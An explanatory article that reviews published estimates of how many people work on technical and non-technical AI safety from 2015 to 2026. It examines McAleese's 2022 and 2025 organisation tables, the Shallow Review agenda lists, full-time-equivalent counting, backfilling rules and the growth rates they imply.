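# How many AI alignment researchers and research agendas there are: published estimates, 2015 to 2026

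## What the estimates count and why people make them

Technical AI safety is research on AI systems, or the theory behind them, that aims to prevent serious unintended harm from advanced AI. Researchers try to work out what trained models are computing, test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to supervise systems that may come to outperform their supervisors, and study what it means for a machine to have goals. Alignment research is another name for roughly the same work.

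Since about 2015, a few people have tried to count AI alignment researchers and list their lines of work. Most of the results are forum posts with a spreadsheet attached, and the figures differ widely. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time workers in total. Two years earlier, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of every active line of work its compilers could find, had estimated that about 1,000 people worked on just one of its entries, which covered adjusting a model's behaviour through ordinary training on feedback.

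Both numbers are defensible because they count different groups. The estimate of 1,000 includes the company teams that turn a raw model into a usable product, since getting a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests is a kind of alignment. McAleese looked for teams that work full-time on advancing safety or on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and most of those company teams don't fit that description.

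### Technical work and governance work

An earlier post by McAleese, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This definition mostly excludes nearer-term problems such as biased algorithms and the safety of self-driving cars. McAleese divided the field into technical research, which covers machine-learning work and conceptual work on the nature of the problem, and non-technical research, which covers governance, policy and "meta-level work such as this post".

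McAleese's 2025 count has about 600 technical and 500 non-technical people, so a writer citing it can put the field at 600 or 1,100, depending on whether they include the non-technical side. Some organisations do both kinds of work or have switched from one to the other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation in the 2025 tables, turned from research to policy, and McAleese entered it twice, as a technical group of 10 that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy group of 5 that opened the same year. The UK's AI Security Institute appears in both tables, with 50 technical staff and 25 on governance.

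The agenda reviews define their scope differently. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the successor to the 2023 index, covers work intended to stop very capable systems from having large unintended effects on the world, a broader criterion than existential risk. The 2025 edition, by the consultancy Arb Research, uses nearly the same wording but excludes misuse, policy, strategy, standards and security. By contrast, McAleese's technical table includes five AI-security organisations, with 21 staff in total.

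Evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and tends to do, are a bigger borderline case. The 2024 review calls them arguably not safety work in themselves "but a useful input", and still lists them. In McAleese's 2025 table, the three organisations in that category account for 100 of the 604 active staff. Someone with a stricter definition of safety research could therefore reduce the total by about a sixth while accepting the staff count for every organisation.

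These definitions all classify work by its purpose, which is awkward because two people can run the same experiment for different reasons. University researchers are probably the hardest to classify. The 2023 index was compiled without a search for academics who do this kind of work but don't call it alignment.

### People and full-time equivalents

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work for a year. In McAleese's 2022 example, two researchers who each work 20 hours a week make one FTE. McAleese chose this unit to estimate research capacity, and used "researcher" broadly to include engineers and analysts as well as scientists.

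The unit matters most at large companies. If a company has ten engineers who each spend a quarter of their time on safety, a headcount gives ten, an FTE count gives two and a half, and a count of people who work only on safety gives zero. When a reader asked why the 2025 figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small, McAleese acknowledged that the method picks up dedicated teams and that many other staff could be working on safety some of the time.

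Full-time equivalents (FTEs) are a better unit than headcount but harder to measure, because nobody outside an organisation sees how its people spend their time. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, wrote in 2023 that FTEs would be the ideal measure but were difficult to estimate, and gave its figure in people (around 400, including governance and advocacy). The 2024 review puts many of its entries into broad bands, such as 1–10, 10–50 or 100+ FTEs, and adding these up gives a range too wide to be much use.

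### What an agenda is

A research agenda is a line of work that spans several papers, and often several organisations, with shared aims, methods or people. The 2025 review's *Methodology* page gives the test its compilers applied: "Similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators." Any one of these is enough, so agendas vary widely in how organised they are. The page's examples range from Anthropic's circuits research, a tightly organised effort to trace which parts of a network carry out which computations, to "iterative alignment", the reviews' name for the feedback training behind the figure of 1,000. The page describes iterative alignment as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious".

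The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) matches research agendas to problems, meaning things that could go wrong. It lists 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 that could help with corrigibility, a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown. An agenda can appear under several problems, so these counts cannot be added to get the total number of agendas.

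Projects are smaller than agendas, and one agenda may contain many of them. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and mentor streams offered by four training programmes in 2026 and found them different in kind from agendas, "more like a bet than a menu". Each is a bet on one direction for training new people.

An agenda can span several organisations, and an organisation can pursue several agendas. The 2024 entry on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into separately interpretable pieces, names researchers at two commercial rivals, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The 2023 index has a separate section for labs that were "making lots of bets rather than following one agenda". Sometimes team, organisation and agenda do coincide. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and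 Why*, a 2022 overview arranged mainly by organisation, describes Truthful AI as about ten people with one research project. The 2025 review lists about 70 agendas and McAleese's 2025 table lists 70 technical organisations, but the entries in the two lists do not correspond.

The 2024 review's method section calls an agenda "an odd unit" because an agenda can be larger than one team and a researcher can work on several. Eric Michaud, an interpretability researcher, appears under three entries in that edition, so adding up staff across entries would count some people more than once. Counting agendas also leaves out exploratory research, or as the review puts it, "anything which doesn't have a manifesto", so a headcount can include people who appear under no agenda.

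The number of agendas therefore depends heavily on the judgment of whoever draws up the list. Two careful reviewers could probably read the same year's papers and differ widely, with one counting 40 agendas and the other 100. The 2024 review labels iterative alignment a "non-agenda" but still includes an entry for it. The 2025 team drafted a taxonomy, then split and merged agendas as they worked through the papers. They also tried having an AI model revise the taxonomy from the papers up, but thought the results weren't very good.

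### What the counts are for

People count AI alignment researchers mostly to support arguments about how neglected the field is. McAleese wrote in 2022 that the value of additional work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is. The idea is that the first people to enter a field take the most promising problems and leave less promising ones for those who arrive later. 80,000 Hours published its own figure under the heading "Neglectedness estimate".

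In a simple model, the total value of a field's work is V = k ln N, where N is the number of researchers, so one more researcher adds about k/N. If the field doubles from 300 to 600, an extra person adds half as much value as at 300. If the true figure is 1,600 because the count should include company training teams, an extra person adds less than a fifth as much. The constant k represents how much the problem matters and how easily effort makes progress on it, and a headcount doesn't help estimate it.

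It is unclear whether returns diminish like this. McAleese's 2022 post also looked at output on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post their work, and fitted it with Lotka's law, under which the number of people who publish x articles is C/xⁿ, where C is the number who publish one. Doubling C doubles the total number of articles, so the thousandth researcher adds as many as the hundredth. This result follows directly from the formula, because C multiplies every term. The neglectedness argument therefore depends on later articles being worth less, even if they are just as numerous. McAleese also wrote that more researchers speed up progress if large problems can be broken into parts that people can work on in parallel.

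Claims that AI safety is neglected also depend on a comparison, and people choose very different ones. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued in 2022 that safety was far from saturated, comparing about 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 working to make AI more capable. McAleese thought the 100,000 figure was much too high, because only researchers who push the state of the art forward should count. Olson (2026) makes a similar argument to Todd's in the newspaper article *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggesting that the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A commenter on McAleese's 2025 post was less worried, noting that the Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers (a figure the commenter got from ChatGPT) and that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another replied that having too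 few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many.

Lists of agendas have a more practical purpose. The 2023 index opened by saying that nobody can optimise an allocation of resources without knowing the current one. The 2024 edition was written for three groups: newcomers who want to know their options and the standing criticisms of each, policy people who need to know whom to ask, and funders who want to see what already has money. The lists seem to have helped at least some of these readers. A commenter from MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, said the 2023 list would help in planning its next summer cohort. Informing funders has gone less well. The 2024 edition said that tracking grants "proves to be hard", and the 2025 edition stopped collating public funding figures.

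One reader told the reviewers not to publish, arguing that the list's length misleads people into thinking there has been a lot of progress. The reviewers disagreed and published with a warning that activity is not the same as progress.

### Growth rates

People who have two counts usually want a growth rate. The standard one is the constant yearly percentage that turns the first count into the last:

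g = (N₂/N₁)^(1/t) − 1

N₁ is the earlier count, N₂ the later one and t the number of years between them. McAleese had about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The ratio is 2, its cube root is 1.26, and so g is 26% a year. (Going forward, 300 becomes 378, then 476, then 600.)

The accuracy of the growth rate depends on how well the two counts match. The Stanford Center for AI Safety was founded in 2018 and has 20 FTEs in the 2025 table, but it is missing from the 2022 table. If McAleese's search missed 100 people in 2022, the true starting point was 400, and growth was 14% a year instead of 26%. McAleese's own figure, from a curve fitted to estimates for every year since 2010, is 21%, and the 2025 review's *Methodology* page gives around 20%. These figures are close enough that about 20% a year seems reasonable for the field as McAleese defines it, but they are weak evidence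 about the company training teams.

### Scope, unit and names

Anyone who counts this field has to settle three things: who is in scope, what the unit is, and where the names come from.

| Count | Scope | Unit | Where the names come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* | Work on existential risk from AI, technical and non-technical | FTE | Staff pages, people inside the organisations, publication lists, LinkedIn |
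| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Technical and non-technical safety organisations | FTE | Team pages, LinkedIn, published output, then "an intuitive guess" |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* | Technical work only | Agenda | The previous year's list, papers, conferences, forum posts |
| Arb Research, 2025 edition | Technical work only, without misuse or security | Agenda | Keyword searches, the papers of about 120 researchers, forum posts, link collections |
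| Garg | Four fellowships | Project | Public lists of projects and mentors |

Writers tend to state their scope and unit near the top but leave the source of names to a footnote or a reply in the comments, although the source can change the total just as much. Counting authors on a forum, for instance, counts some people twice, because the same table already lists them under their employers. A reader noticed this in McAleese's 2022 draft, and McAleese fixed it by going through the previous six months of authors by hand. Keyword searches can also return unrelated work. The 2025 review searched the preprint server arXiv for "alignment" and had to discard papers on sequence indexing, which uses the same word.

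None of these methods covers private work, and all of them more easily find people who publish where the person counting already looks. The 2024 review, which was posted on the forum LessWrong, said that parts of AI safety had become mainstream, so it was hard to find everyone who didn't post there. This undercounting should get worse as the field spreads into ordinary university departments and companies.

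## Early guesses, 2015 to 2021

Before McAleese's 2022 table of organisations, people describing how small the field was usually gave a single round number. Most of these numbers were between 30 and 100, and few came with a list of names. Later writers used them as baselines for growth rates.

### Money before people

Some of the earliest figures are in dollars. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) argued that the problem was neglected, citing total research funding of "well under $10 million a year". In 2017, Robert Wiblin's longer profile of the problem for the same organisation estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working directly on it. The profile counts strategy research, such as how governments should respond to advanced AI, as part of the work, so the upper limit of 100 covers more than technical researchers.

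The most detailed evidence from this period is in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an article from the Centre for Effective Altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many early safety researchers came from it.) The article adds up the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. The totals were $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016.

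The article also gives staff numbers for the main technical teams at the end of 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had 7 research fellows. Google DeepMind had 3 to 4 FTEs, most of whom had just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had 0.5 to 1.5. If that last range applies to each company separately, the four teams had between 11 and 14 people. The DeepMind figure came from "anecdotal hiring information", and the estimates of how much time company researchers spent on safety came from conversations with some of them and with outsiders.

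The budgets allow a rough check on the headcounts. MIRI spent $1.75 million and had 7 fellows, or $250,000 per fellow including the cost of other staff. At that rate, the field's 2016 spending would pay for about 26 researchers, and Wiblin's figure of $9 million for 2017 would pay for 36. The number of technical researchers would be lower because some of the money went to strategy and outreach, but higher because a lightly funded researcher at a non-profit cost roughly a tenth as much as one at OpenAI.

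Benjamin Todd's estimate of about 30 researchers in 2017 fits this well. Todd gave it in hindsight, in a 2022 Twitter thread that McAleese summarised in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. Wiblin's "fewer than 100" was probably true too, and the actual number was probably well below 100.

### The field in 2015

Both headcounts for 2015 were made a decade later. The model in McAleese's 2025 post estimates that there were about 50 technical FTEs that year. A commenter who was around at the time thought this was too high and would have guessed at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed, explaining that the model assumes each organisation has had its present number of staff since the year it started.

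The two estimates might differ by more than 20 people if both covered the same work. The commenter's 30 seems to cover all research on existential risk from AI, including strategy, while McAleese's 50 covers only technical work.

The spending figures support the commenter. In 2014 almost all the work was done at MIRI and at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which according to Wiblin had grown to 16 staff by 2015, including managers and administrators. At MIRI's cost per fellow, the field's 2015 budget would pay for 13 researchers. One person's memory is weak evidence, but the field was then small enough for one person to know most of it, and the direction of the model's error is known.

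The field probably grew between 2015 and 2017, even though the 2015 figure and Todd's 2017 figure are both 30 people. The 2015 figure is an upper limit on a broader group. Spending tripled over the same period, partly because of higher salaries. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* points out that several key researchers moved from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost far more.

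### Figures for 2018 to 2021

McAleese's list of past estimates includes a Vox article that put about 50 people in full-time technical safety work in 2020, but the year may be wrong. The article may be *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, which the EA Handbook (2020), a reading course on effective altruism, reposted in November 2020. That article's web address contains the date 21 December 2018, so the estimate would describe the field in 2018.

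Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) included an actual tally. Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew of 37 who worked on safety full-time. An annual literature roundup for 2019 covered about 110 researchers who had published that year. A mailing list for people interested in AI safety had 400 members, almost all of them junior, and the AI Watch database had a raw count of 778, including many false positives. The strictest of these counts, Leech's 37 full-time workers, is close to Vox's 50.

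Leech's main point was that all such figures, including 80,000 Hours' "fewer than 100", leave out academics whose ordinary research happens to help. The post estimates the relevant share of academic AI research as

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable, and S is the share on the safety of present-day systems. CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps present-day safety, and SL is the share of present-day safety work that also helps with far more advanced systems. Leech started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI.

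As an illustration with invented percentages, suppose there are 90,000 academics and C is 80%, CS 10%, S 2% and SL 10%. SR is then 1%, or 900 people. Leech counted this work as 80% less effective than dedicated work, so the 900 are equivalent to 180 dedicated researchers, nearly twice the number of forum authors. But nobody had measured SL, and because it multiplies both terms, halving it halves the answer.

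Commenters on the post mostly thought the discount should be steeper. One argued that alignment probably needs people who are deliberately trying to solve it. Another said it would be odd to call animal welfare well staffed just because many academics study animals. Leech also doubted that the argument changed the field's priority, since even a larger safety field would be tiny next to the investment in capabilities. The post gives good reason to read the early figures as counts of people who saw themselves as safety researchers, but it isn't enough to produce a replacement number.

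For 2021, McAleese cites a presentation for an estimate of fewer than 100 people working full-time on technical alignment. The presentation is probably State of AI (2021), an annual slide deck on the industry. According to its executive summary, the major AI labs had fewer than 50 full-time safety researchers. Another slide lists fewer than 100 alignment researchers at seven leading organisations. Neither figure includes independent researchers or smaller groups. McAleese's list doesn't mention the restriction to seven organisations, so the estimate looks like a worldwide total.

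The same list has a much higher figure for 2021, with 450 of about 2,000 "highly engaged" members of the effective altruism movement working on AI safety. The description doesn't limit the count to technical or full-time work, which could explain much of the difference.

| Year described | Figure | Basis | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | At most 30 | One commenter's memory | Researchers on existential risk from AI, employer unspecified |
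| 2016 | 11 to 14 | Hiring news and conversations, in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* | MIRI and three industry teams, with part-time work as fractions; no university groups |
| 2017 | Fewer than 100 | Upper limit, from Wiblin | Technical and strategy work, in companies, universities and non-profits |
| 2017 | About 30 | Todd's impression in 2022 | Researchers in safety groups |
| 2018–2020 | 94, of whom 37 full-time | Leech's tally | Alignment Forum authors, whatever their employer |
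| 2020, possibly 2018 | About 50 | Vox, basis unclear | Full-time technical workers |
| 2021 | Fewer than 50, or fewer than 100 | Upper limits, from State of AI | Staff at major labs, or at seven leading organisations |
| 2021 | 450 | Share of the movement's engaged members | Any work on AI safety |

### Ten groups of ten

Todd's 2022 thread is the only early guess published with its reasoning. Todd multiplied about ten AI safety groups by about ten researchers per group to get about 100 researchers.

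McAleese's table from later that year lists 21 named groups with 197 researchers, an average of 9.4 per group. Todd's estimate of the typical group size was therefore almost exactly right, but ten groups was only about half the number in the table. McAleese's summary doesn't name the ten groups Todd had in mind, so the steps below assume they were the ten largest.

| Step | Adds | Running total |
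|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of ten | 100 | 100 |
| Use McAleese's staff figures for the ten largest groups | 42 | 142 |
| Add the other eleven groups | 55 | 197 |
| Add people outside any named group | 80 | 277 |

The second step matters because the biggest groups had well over ten researchers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had 25, and DeepMind and OpenAI had 20 each. The third step adds university labs, such as those of Sam Bowman and Jacob Steinhardt, with 8 each, and start-ups with as few as 2.

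The largest addition is the 80 people who belonged to none of the groups, including independent researchers, graduate students and participants in training programmes. Multiplying the number of groups by group size misses them. Some readers would leave out the trainees and students, and McAleese gave this row a wide range, from 15 to 150. Without the 80, the total is still nearly twice Todd's.

Todd replied to McAleese's post in October 2022, saying that the thread was "off the top of head" and had missed the last year of growth. The missing year explains only part of the gap. McAleese's model has the field growing by 28% a year, so 277 researchers in 2022 would mean about 216 in 2021. By the time of the reply, Todd had raised the estimate to 300 technical researchers, but thought this was more likely to be too high than too low.

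The revision greatly changes any growth rate calculated from Todd's 30 people in 2017. The field grew by 27% a year if it reached 100 people in 2022, or by 58% a year if it reached 300.

### Why round numbers lasted

The estimate of "about 100" survived partly because the field could grow several times over without making it wrong. McAleese described 100 as the generally accepted order-of-magnitude estimate, and kept it as the conservative answer even after counting 277. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, any number from 32 to 316 becomes 100. That range includes Vox's 50, Leech's 94 and Todd's revised 300.

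People also repeated numbers whose origin they didn't know. In 2022, one forum commenter said the latest estimate they had heard was 100 to 200 people working on alignment. The commenter had no good reference for it, but noted that it was compatible with the State of AI slide after adding the independent researchers, smaller organisations and recent growth that the slide left out. This check is sensible but loose, because a limit of 100 on seven organisations is compatible with a wide range of totals.

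The following year's edition of the slide deck also has a scope problem. State of AI's *2022 report launch* (2022) gives an estimate of 300 safety researchers at large AI labs, up from under 100 the year before. McAleese's table for 2022 has 55 at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and its upper bounds for the three add up to only 150. Todd and McAleese both gave 300 as the number of technical researchers everywhere. Someone seems to have applied a figure for the whole field to the labs. If so, much of the apparent tripling in one year comes from the change of scope.

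Estimates also get misdated. In March 2024 Vaipan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether anyone had updated the "only 400 people" figure for AI safety and governance, "dated from 2020", given the many new organisations. McAleese replied that the 400 came from the 2022 post, and suggested updating it with the model's 28% annual growth, which gives about 580 for early 2024. McAleese also suspected that academic work had grown faster than the new organisations, so the true number could be much higher.

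Dating the rough estimate of 400 people to 2020 instead of 2022 makes the field's growth look much slower. McAleese's later total for technical and non-technical work was 1,100 people in 2025. Growth to that total averages 40% a year from the correct starting date of 2022, but only 22% a year from 2020.

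## Counts by organisation in 2022 and 2025

Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, published on 28 September 2022, listed the organisations doing technical AI safety research, estimated how many people worked full-time at each, and added these estimates to get 277. McAleese's updated count, published on 27 September 2025, was 604.

The field therefore seems to have more than doubled in three years. Some of that increase is real, but in 2025 McAleese also found groups that the 2022 list had missed, dropped a row for people outside any organisation, and changed the method for estimating past staff numbers.

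### The 2022 count

McAleese trusted staff pages most as a source for the 2022 figures, with publication lists third and LinkedIn last. McAleese used the publication lists to count everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum, everyone named on a DeepMind publication with a safety tag, and everyone named on an OpenAI publication that McAleese judged to be about safety.

An author count differs from a staff count because it includes people who helped with one safety paper and then went back to other work, and leaves out people who never publish. This is probably one reason the bounds for the big companies are so wide.

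| Group | Estimate | Lower and upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 15–150 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 25 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 |
| Sixteen smaller groups | 105 | 54–188 |
| Total | 277 | 99–558 |

McAleese also graded each row by confidence. Most of the small organisations got "high", and Anthropic was the only technical group to get "low".

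The "Other" row makes up 29% of the total. McAleese compiled it by hand from Alignment Forum posters who worked at none of the listed organisations. A doctoral student who published safety work at machine-learning conferences and never used the forum would be missing from both parts of the table.

McAleese counted 86 people in non-technical work, with a range of 41 to 203. Together with the 277 in technical work, that makes 363. McAleese rounded 277 to 300 and 86 to 100 before adding them, so the overall estimate is 400, about 10% above the unrounded sum.

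### Corrections from readers

McAleese posted the 2022 count on 28 September and revised it over several days as readers objected. In the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Thomas Kwa checked eight of that year's top forum authors and found that the count probably included four or five of them twice. Paul Christiano, for instance, also worked at the Alignment Research Center, and Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI.

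McAleese arrived at the figure of 80 in the "Other" row by checking the authors. A separate table in the post, which McAleese used to model growth, still lists the Alignment Forum as an organisation with 50 researchers. The "Other" row is therefore larger than before despite the removal of duplicates, probably because McAleese merged two earlier categories to make it.

McAleese found 40 people on the Center for Human-Compatible AI's website, of whom 32 were graduate students or interns, and lowered the estimate from 30 to 25. One reader thought that about six people there did recognisable alignment research. Both could see the same staff page, so they disagreed mostly about whether to count students and how closely a person's work had to relate to alignment.

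Readers objected even more to the non-technical table, which at first added up to 93. A commenter called Mauricio argued that the total should be about 55, partly because two of the listed organisations had no full-time non-technical researchers. Within two days, McAleese deleted both and cut the estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, from 10 to 4 and its upper bound from 70 to 10. The bounds were supposed to be 95% confidence intervals, but this one changed so much after a few comments that it is better read as a rough guess.

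### The range of 99 to 558

McAleese calculated the range for the technical total by adding up all 22 lower bounds and then all 22 upper bounds. The total can be as low as 99 only if every count is at its lower bound, with 5 people at DeepMind instead of the estimated 20, and 5 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI instead of the estimated 25. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so they will partly cancel.

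The usual way to combine independent errors is to take the root sum of squares. For the lower end, take the distance from each estimate to its lower bound, square the distances, add them up and take the square root:

√(65² + 20² + 15² + 15² + 10² + …) = √5,416 ≈ 74

The first five terms are for "Other", the Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The same calculation for the upper bounds gives

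√(70² + 25² + 40² + 30² + 25² + …) = √9,485 ≈ 97

The range is then 277 − 74 to 277 + 97, or about 203 to 374. It spans 171 people, compared with 459 for the published range.

Squaring gives the biggest uncertainties most of the weight. "Other" alone contributes 78% of the sum for the lower end and 52% for the upper end, so a better count of people outside organisations would have narrowed the range more than rechecking every small group. Zach Stein-Perlman commented that a better estimate of independent researchers seemed important and tractable.

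The errors probably aren't fully independent, because one person made all the estimates using the same idea of who counts as a safety researcher. If McAleese counted too many students at one university group, the same is likely at the others. The right range is therefore somewhat wider than 203 to 374, but only a very unlikely series of errors in the same direction would bring the total to 99 or 558.

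Both ranges also leave out organisations that McAleese didn't know about. McAleese acknowledged in a footnote that the table had probably missed some groups and that the true figures could be higher. The 2025 table shows that the earlier one missed at least 20.

### The 2025 count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists more organisations but gives no bounds for its estimates. McAleese searched for organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers. Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS also shared a list of organisations. McAleese explained this method only after a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI asked about it in the comments.

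McAleese gives 67 active technical organisations with 604 FTEs, plus three closed ones that bring the total to 629 FTEs. The table now has 66 active rows because McAleese deleted a duplicate. Apart Research, a non-profit that runs research hackathons, had appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, which McAleese told a reader was a mistake. Apart now has one row with 30 FTEs, but the foot of the table still shows the old total of 645.

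Apart had 4 researchers in the 2022 table and 30 FTEs in the 2025 table, the same number of FTEs as Google DeepMind.

McAleese sorted the organisations into categories. The categories with the most organisations are miscellaneous research (15), large language model (LLM) safety (14) and interpretability (10). McAleese wrote that the same three also lead by staff, but the order by staff in the table is different.

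| Category | Active organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 15 | 190 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 |
| LLM safety | 14 | 82 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 3 | 29 |
| All others | 21 | 81 |

The UK's AI Security Institute employs half of the evaluations staff. Each organisation has only one category, so the staff figures are a poor guide to what people research. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, while all of Google DeepMind's staff, including its interpretability team, count as miscellaneous research.

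The miscellaneous category also includes organisations that mainly help other people do research. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd names MATS, Constellation, the London Initiative for Safe AI, PIBBSS and Apart as field-building organisations. Together they have 83 FTEs in the technical table, or 14% of the total. Some of these people do research, but McAleese's 2022 definition classed "meta-level work" as non-technical.

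The non-technical total has more serious problems. McAleese gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but the published table lists only 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. The 2022 total was 86, so the two totals taken literally would mean growth of 80% a year. The count for the Leverhulme Centre, which was cut to 4 people in 2022 after readers objected, is back at 25. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, someone who works there estimated that perhaps a quarter of its work is relevant to the governance of very advanced AI, which would be about 6 people. McAleese agreed that 25 might be too high. The largest non-technical row, with 50 FTEs, is the European AI Office, a regulator that didn't exist in 2022.

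### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

McAleese put Anthropic at 40 full-time staff and Google DeepMind at 30 by estimating how many people it would take to produce their research agendas and published work. Several readers thought the figures for the leading AI companies were too low. One commenter believed DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people.

The fall in the companies' share of the field also looks doubtful. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had 55 of the 277 technical researchers (20%) in 2022 and 85 of 604 (14%) in 2025, and OpenAI's count fell from 20 researchers to 15. These companies were expanding fast, and McAleese accepted that the count could be too low for that reason, although their share could also have fallen if outside groups multiplied very quickly.

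Doubling the figures for both Anthropic and DeepMind would add 70 people and raise the total by 12%. The total would change substantially only if the definition also expanded to include staff who spend part of their time on safety.

That definition is getting harder to apply. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that in August 2024 their team, DeepMind's main group working on existential risk, did much of the work on the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks from new models. By July 2026, "a huge number of teams across Google" were involved. A row for the dedicated team would miss most of this newer work, but a row for everyone involved would include many people who spend little of their time on it.

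### How backfilling works

McAleese wanted to show growth over many years but had staff estimates only for the year of each count. McAleese therefore backfilled the earlier years, estimating each organisation's past size from its present size and the year it started. The 2022 and 2025 counts used different rules for this.

In 2022, McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero. If an organisation started in year f and has N staff in year T, its staff in an earlier year y is

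S(y) = N × (y − f) / (T − f)

In 2025, McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, so S(y) = N for every year since it started.

If a group started in 2015 and has ten people in 2025, the straight-line rule adds one person a year, giving 1 in 2016, 5 in 2020 and 10 in 2025. The constant rule gives 10 from the beginning. DeepMind has 30 FTEs in the 2025 table and a starting date of 2010, so the straight-line rule adds two FTEs a year.

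| Year | Ten-person group, straight line | Ten-person group, constant | DeepMind, straight line | DeepMind, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | – | – | 0 | 30 |
| 2015 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 2016 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| 2020 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 2025 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

The Centre for Effective Altruism put DeepMind's safety staff at 3 to 4 FTEs at the end of 2016. In the DeepMind row, the straight-line rule gives about three times as many and the constant rule more than eight times as many. Both rules assume that DeepMind began hiring safety researchers when the company started, but most of its safety staff in 2016 had only just joined.

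McAleese suggested returning to something like the straight line, with one FTE in an organisation's first year, but noted that this would be wrong for organisations that hire quickly and then level off.

Backfilling can also undercount earlier years, because a list compiled in 2025 can easily miss groups that had already closed. Encultured AI had 2 researchers in the 2022 table but isn't in the 2025 table, even as a closed organisation, so the reconstructed figure for 2022 omits it. The effect is tiny here, but it would be larger in a field where more groups fail.

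### What backfilling does to growth rates

The constant rule keeps each organisation's headcount fixed from the year it opens. Anthropic, for example, is counted as having 40 safety researchers every year from 2021, the year it started. The total rises only when a new organisation opens, so it doesn't reflect hiring at existing ones.

The rule therefore makes the curve too flat. The rows for organisations that had started by 2010 add up to 50 people that year, 30 of them at DeepMind. Growth from 50 to 604 over 15 years averages 18% a year. If DeepMind had no safety researchers in 2010, the starting figure is 20 and the average rises to 26%. McAleese's 21% comes from a curve fitted to all the years instead of just the first and last, but the same inflated early figures lower it too.

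The two totals don't need backfilling, because McAleese estimated staff numbers for each year at the time. They give

(604/277)^(1/3) − 1 = 30% a year

Rounding the totals to 300 and 600 takes four percentage points off this.

The years from 2022 to 2025 show how much the rule matters. All these growth rates end at the same 604 people.

| Starting figure for 2022 | People in 2022 | Annual growth to 2025 |
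|---|---|---|
| 2025 table, constant rule | 386 | 16% |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 277 | 30% |
| 2025 table, straight-line rule | 132 | 66% |

The straight-line figure is too low, since it assigns zero staff to every organisation that started in 2022. The constant rule overcounts staff at organisations like Anthropic that have grown since then. McAleese's count from the time falls between the two estimates. This is some evidence that his count was about right, but the estimates are too far apart for this to be a strict test.

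At 21% a year, 604 people become about 1,570 by 2030, and at 30% they become about 2,200. The choice of rate also affects comparisons with the rest of the AI industry. One commenter estimated that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year and concluded that safety was growing more slowly. That may be right, but the commenter compared the companies' actual growth in staff with a curve that leaves out hiring at existing safety organisations. With the 30% rate from McAleese's two totals, the difference is small or absent.

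Other published growth rates are close to McAleese's but not clearly independent of it. McAleese co-wrote the 2025 agenda review, which gives about 20%. Kidd, who supplied data for the 2025 count, wrote in a post that "deployed research talent" was growing by 25% a year, but said the post contained a lot of hot takes with less evidence than Kidd would have liked.

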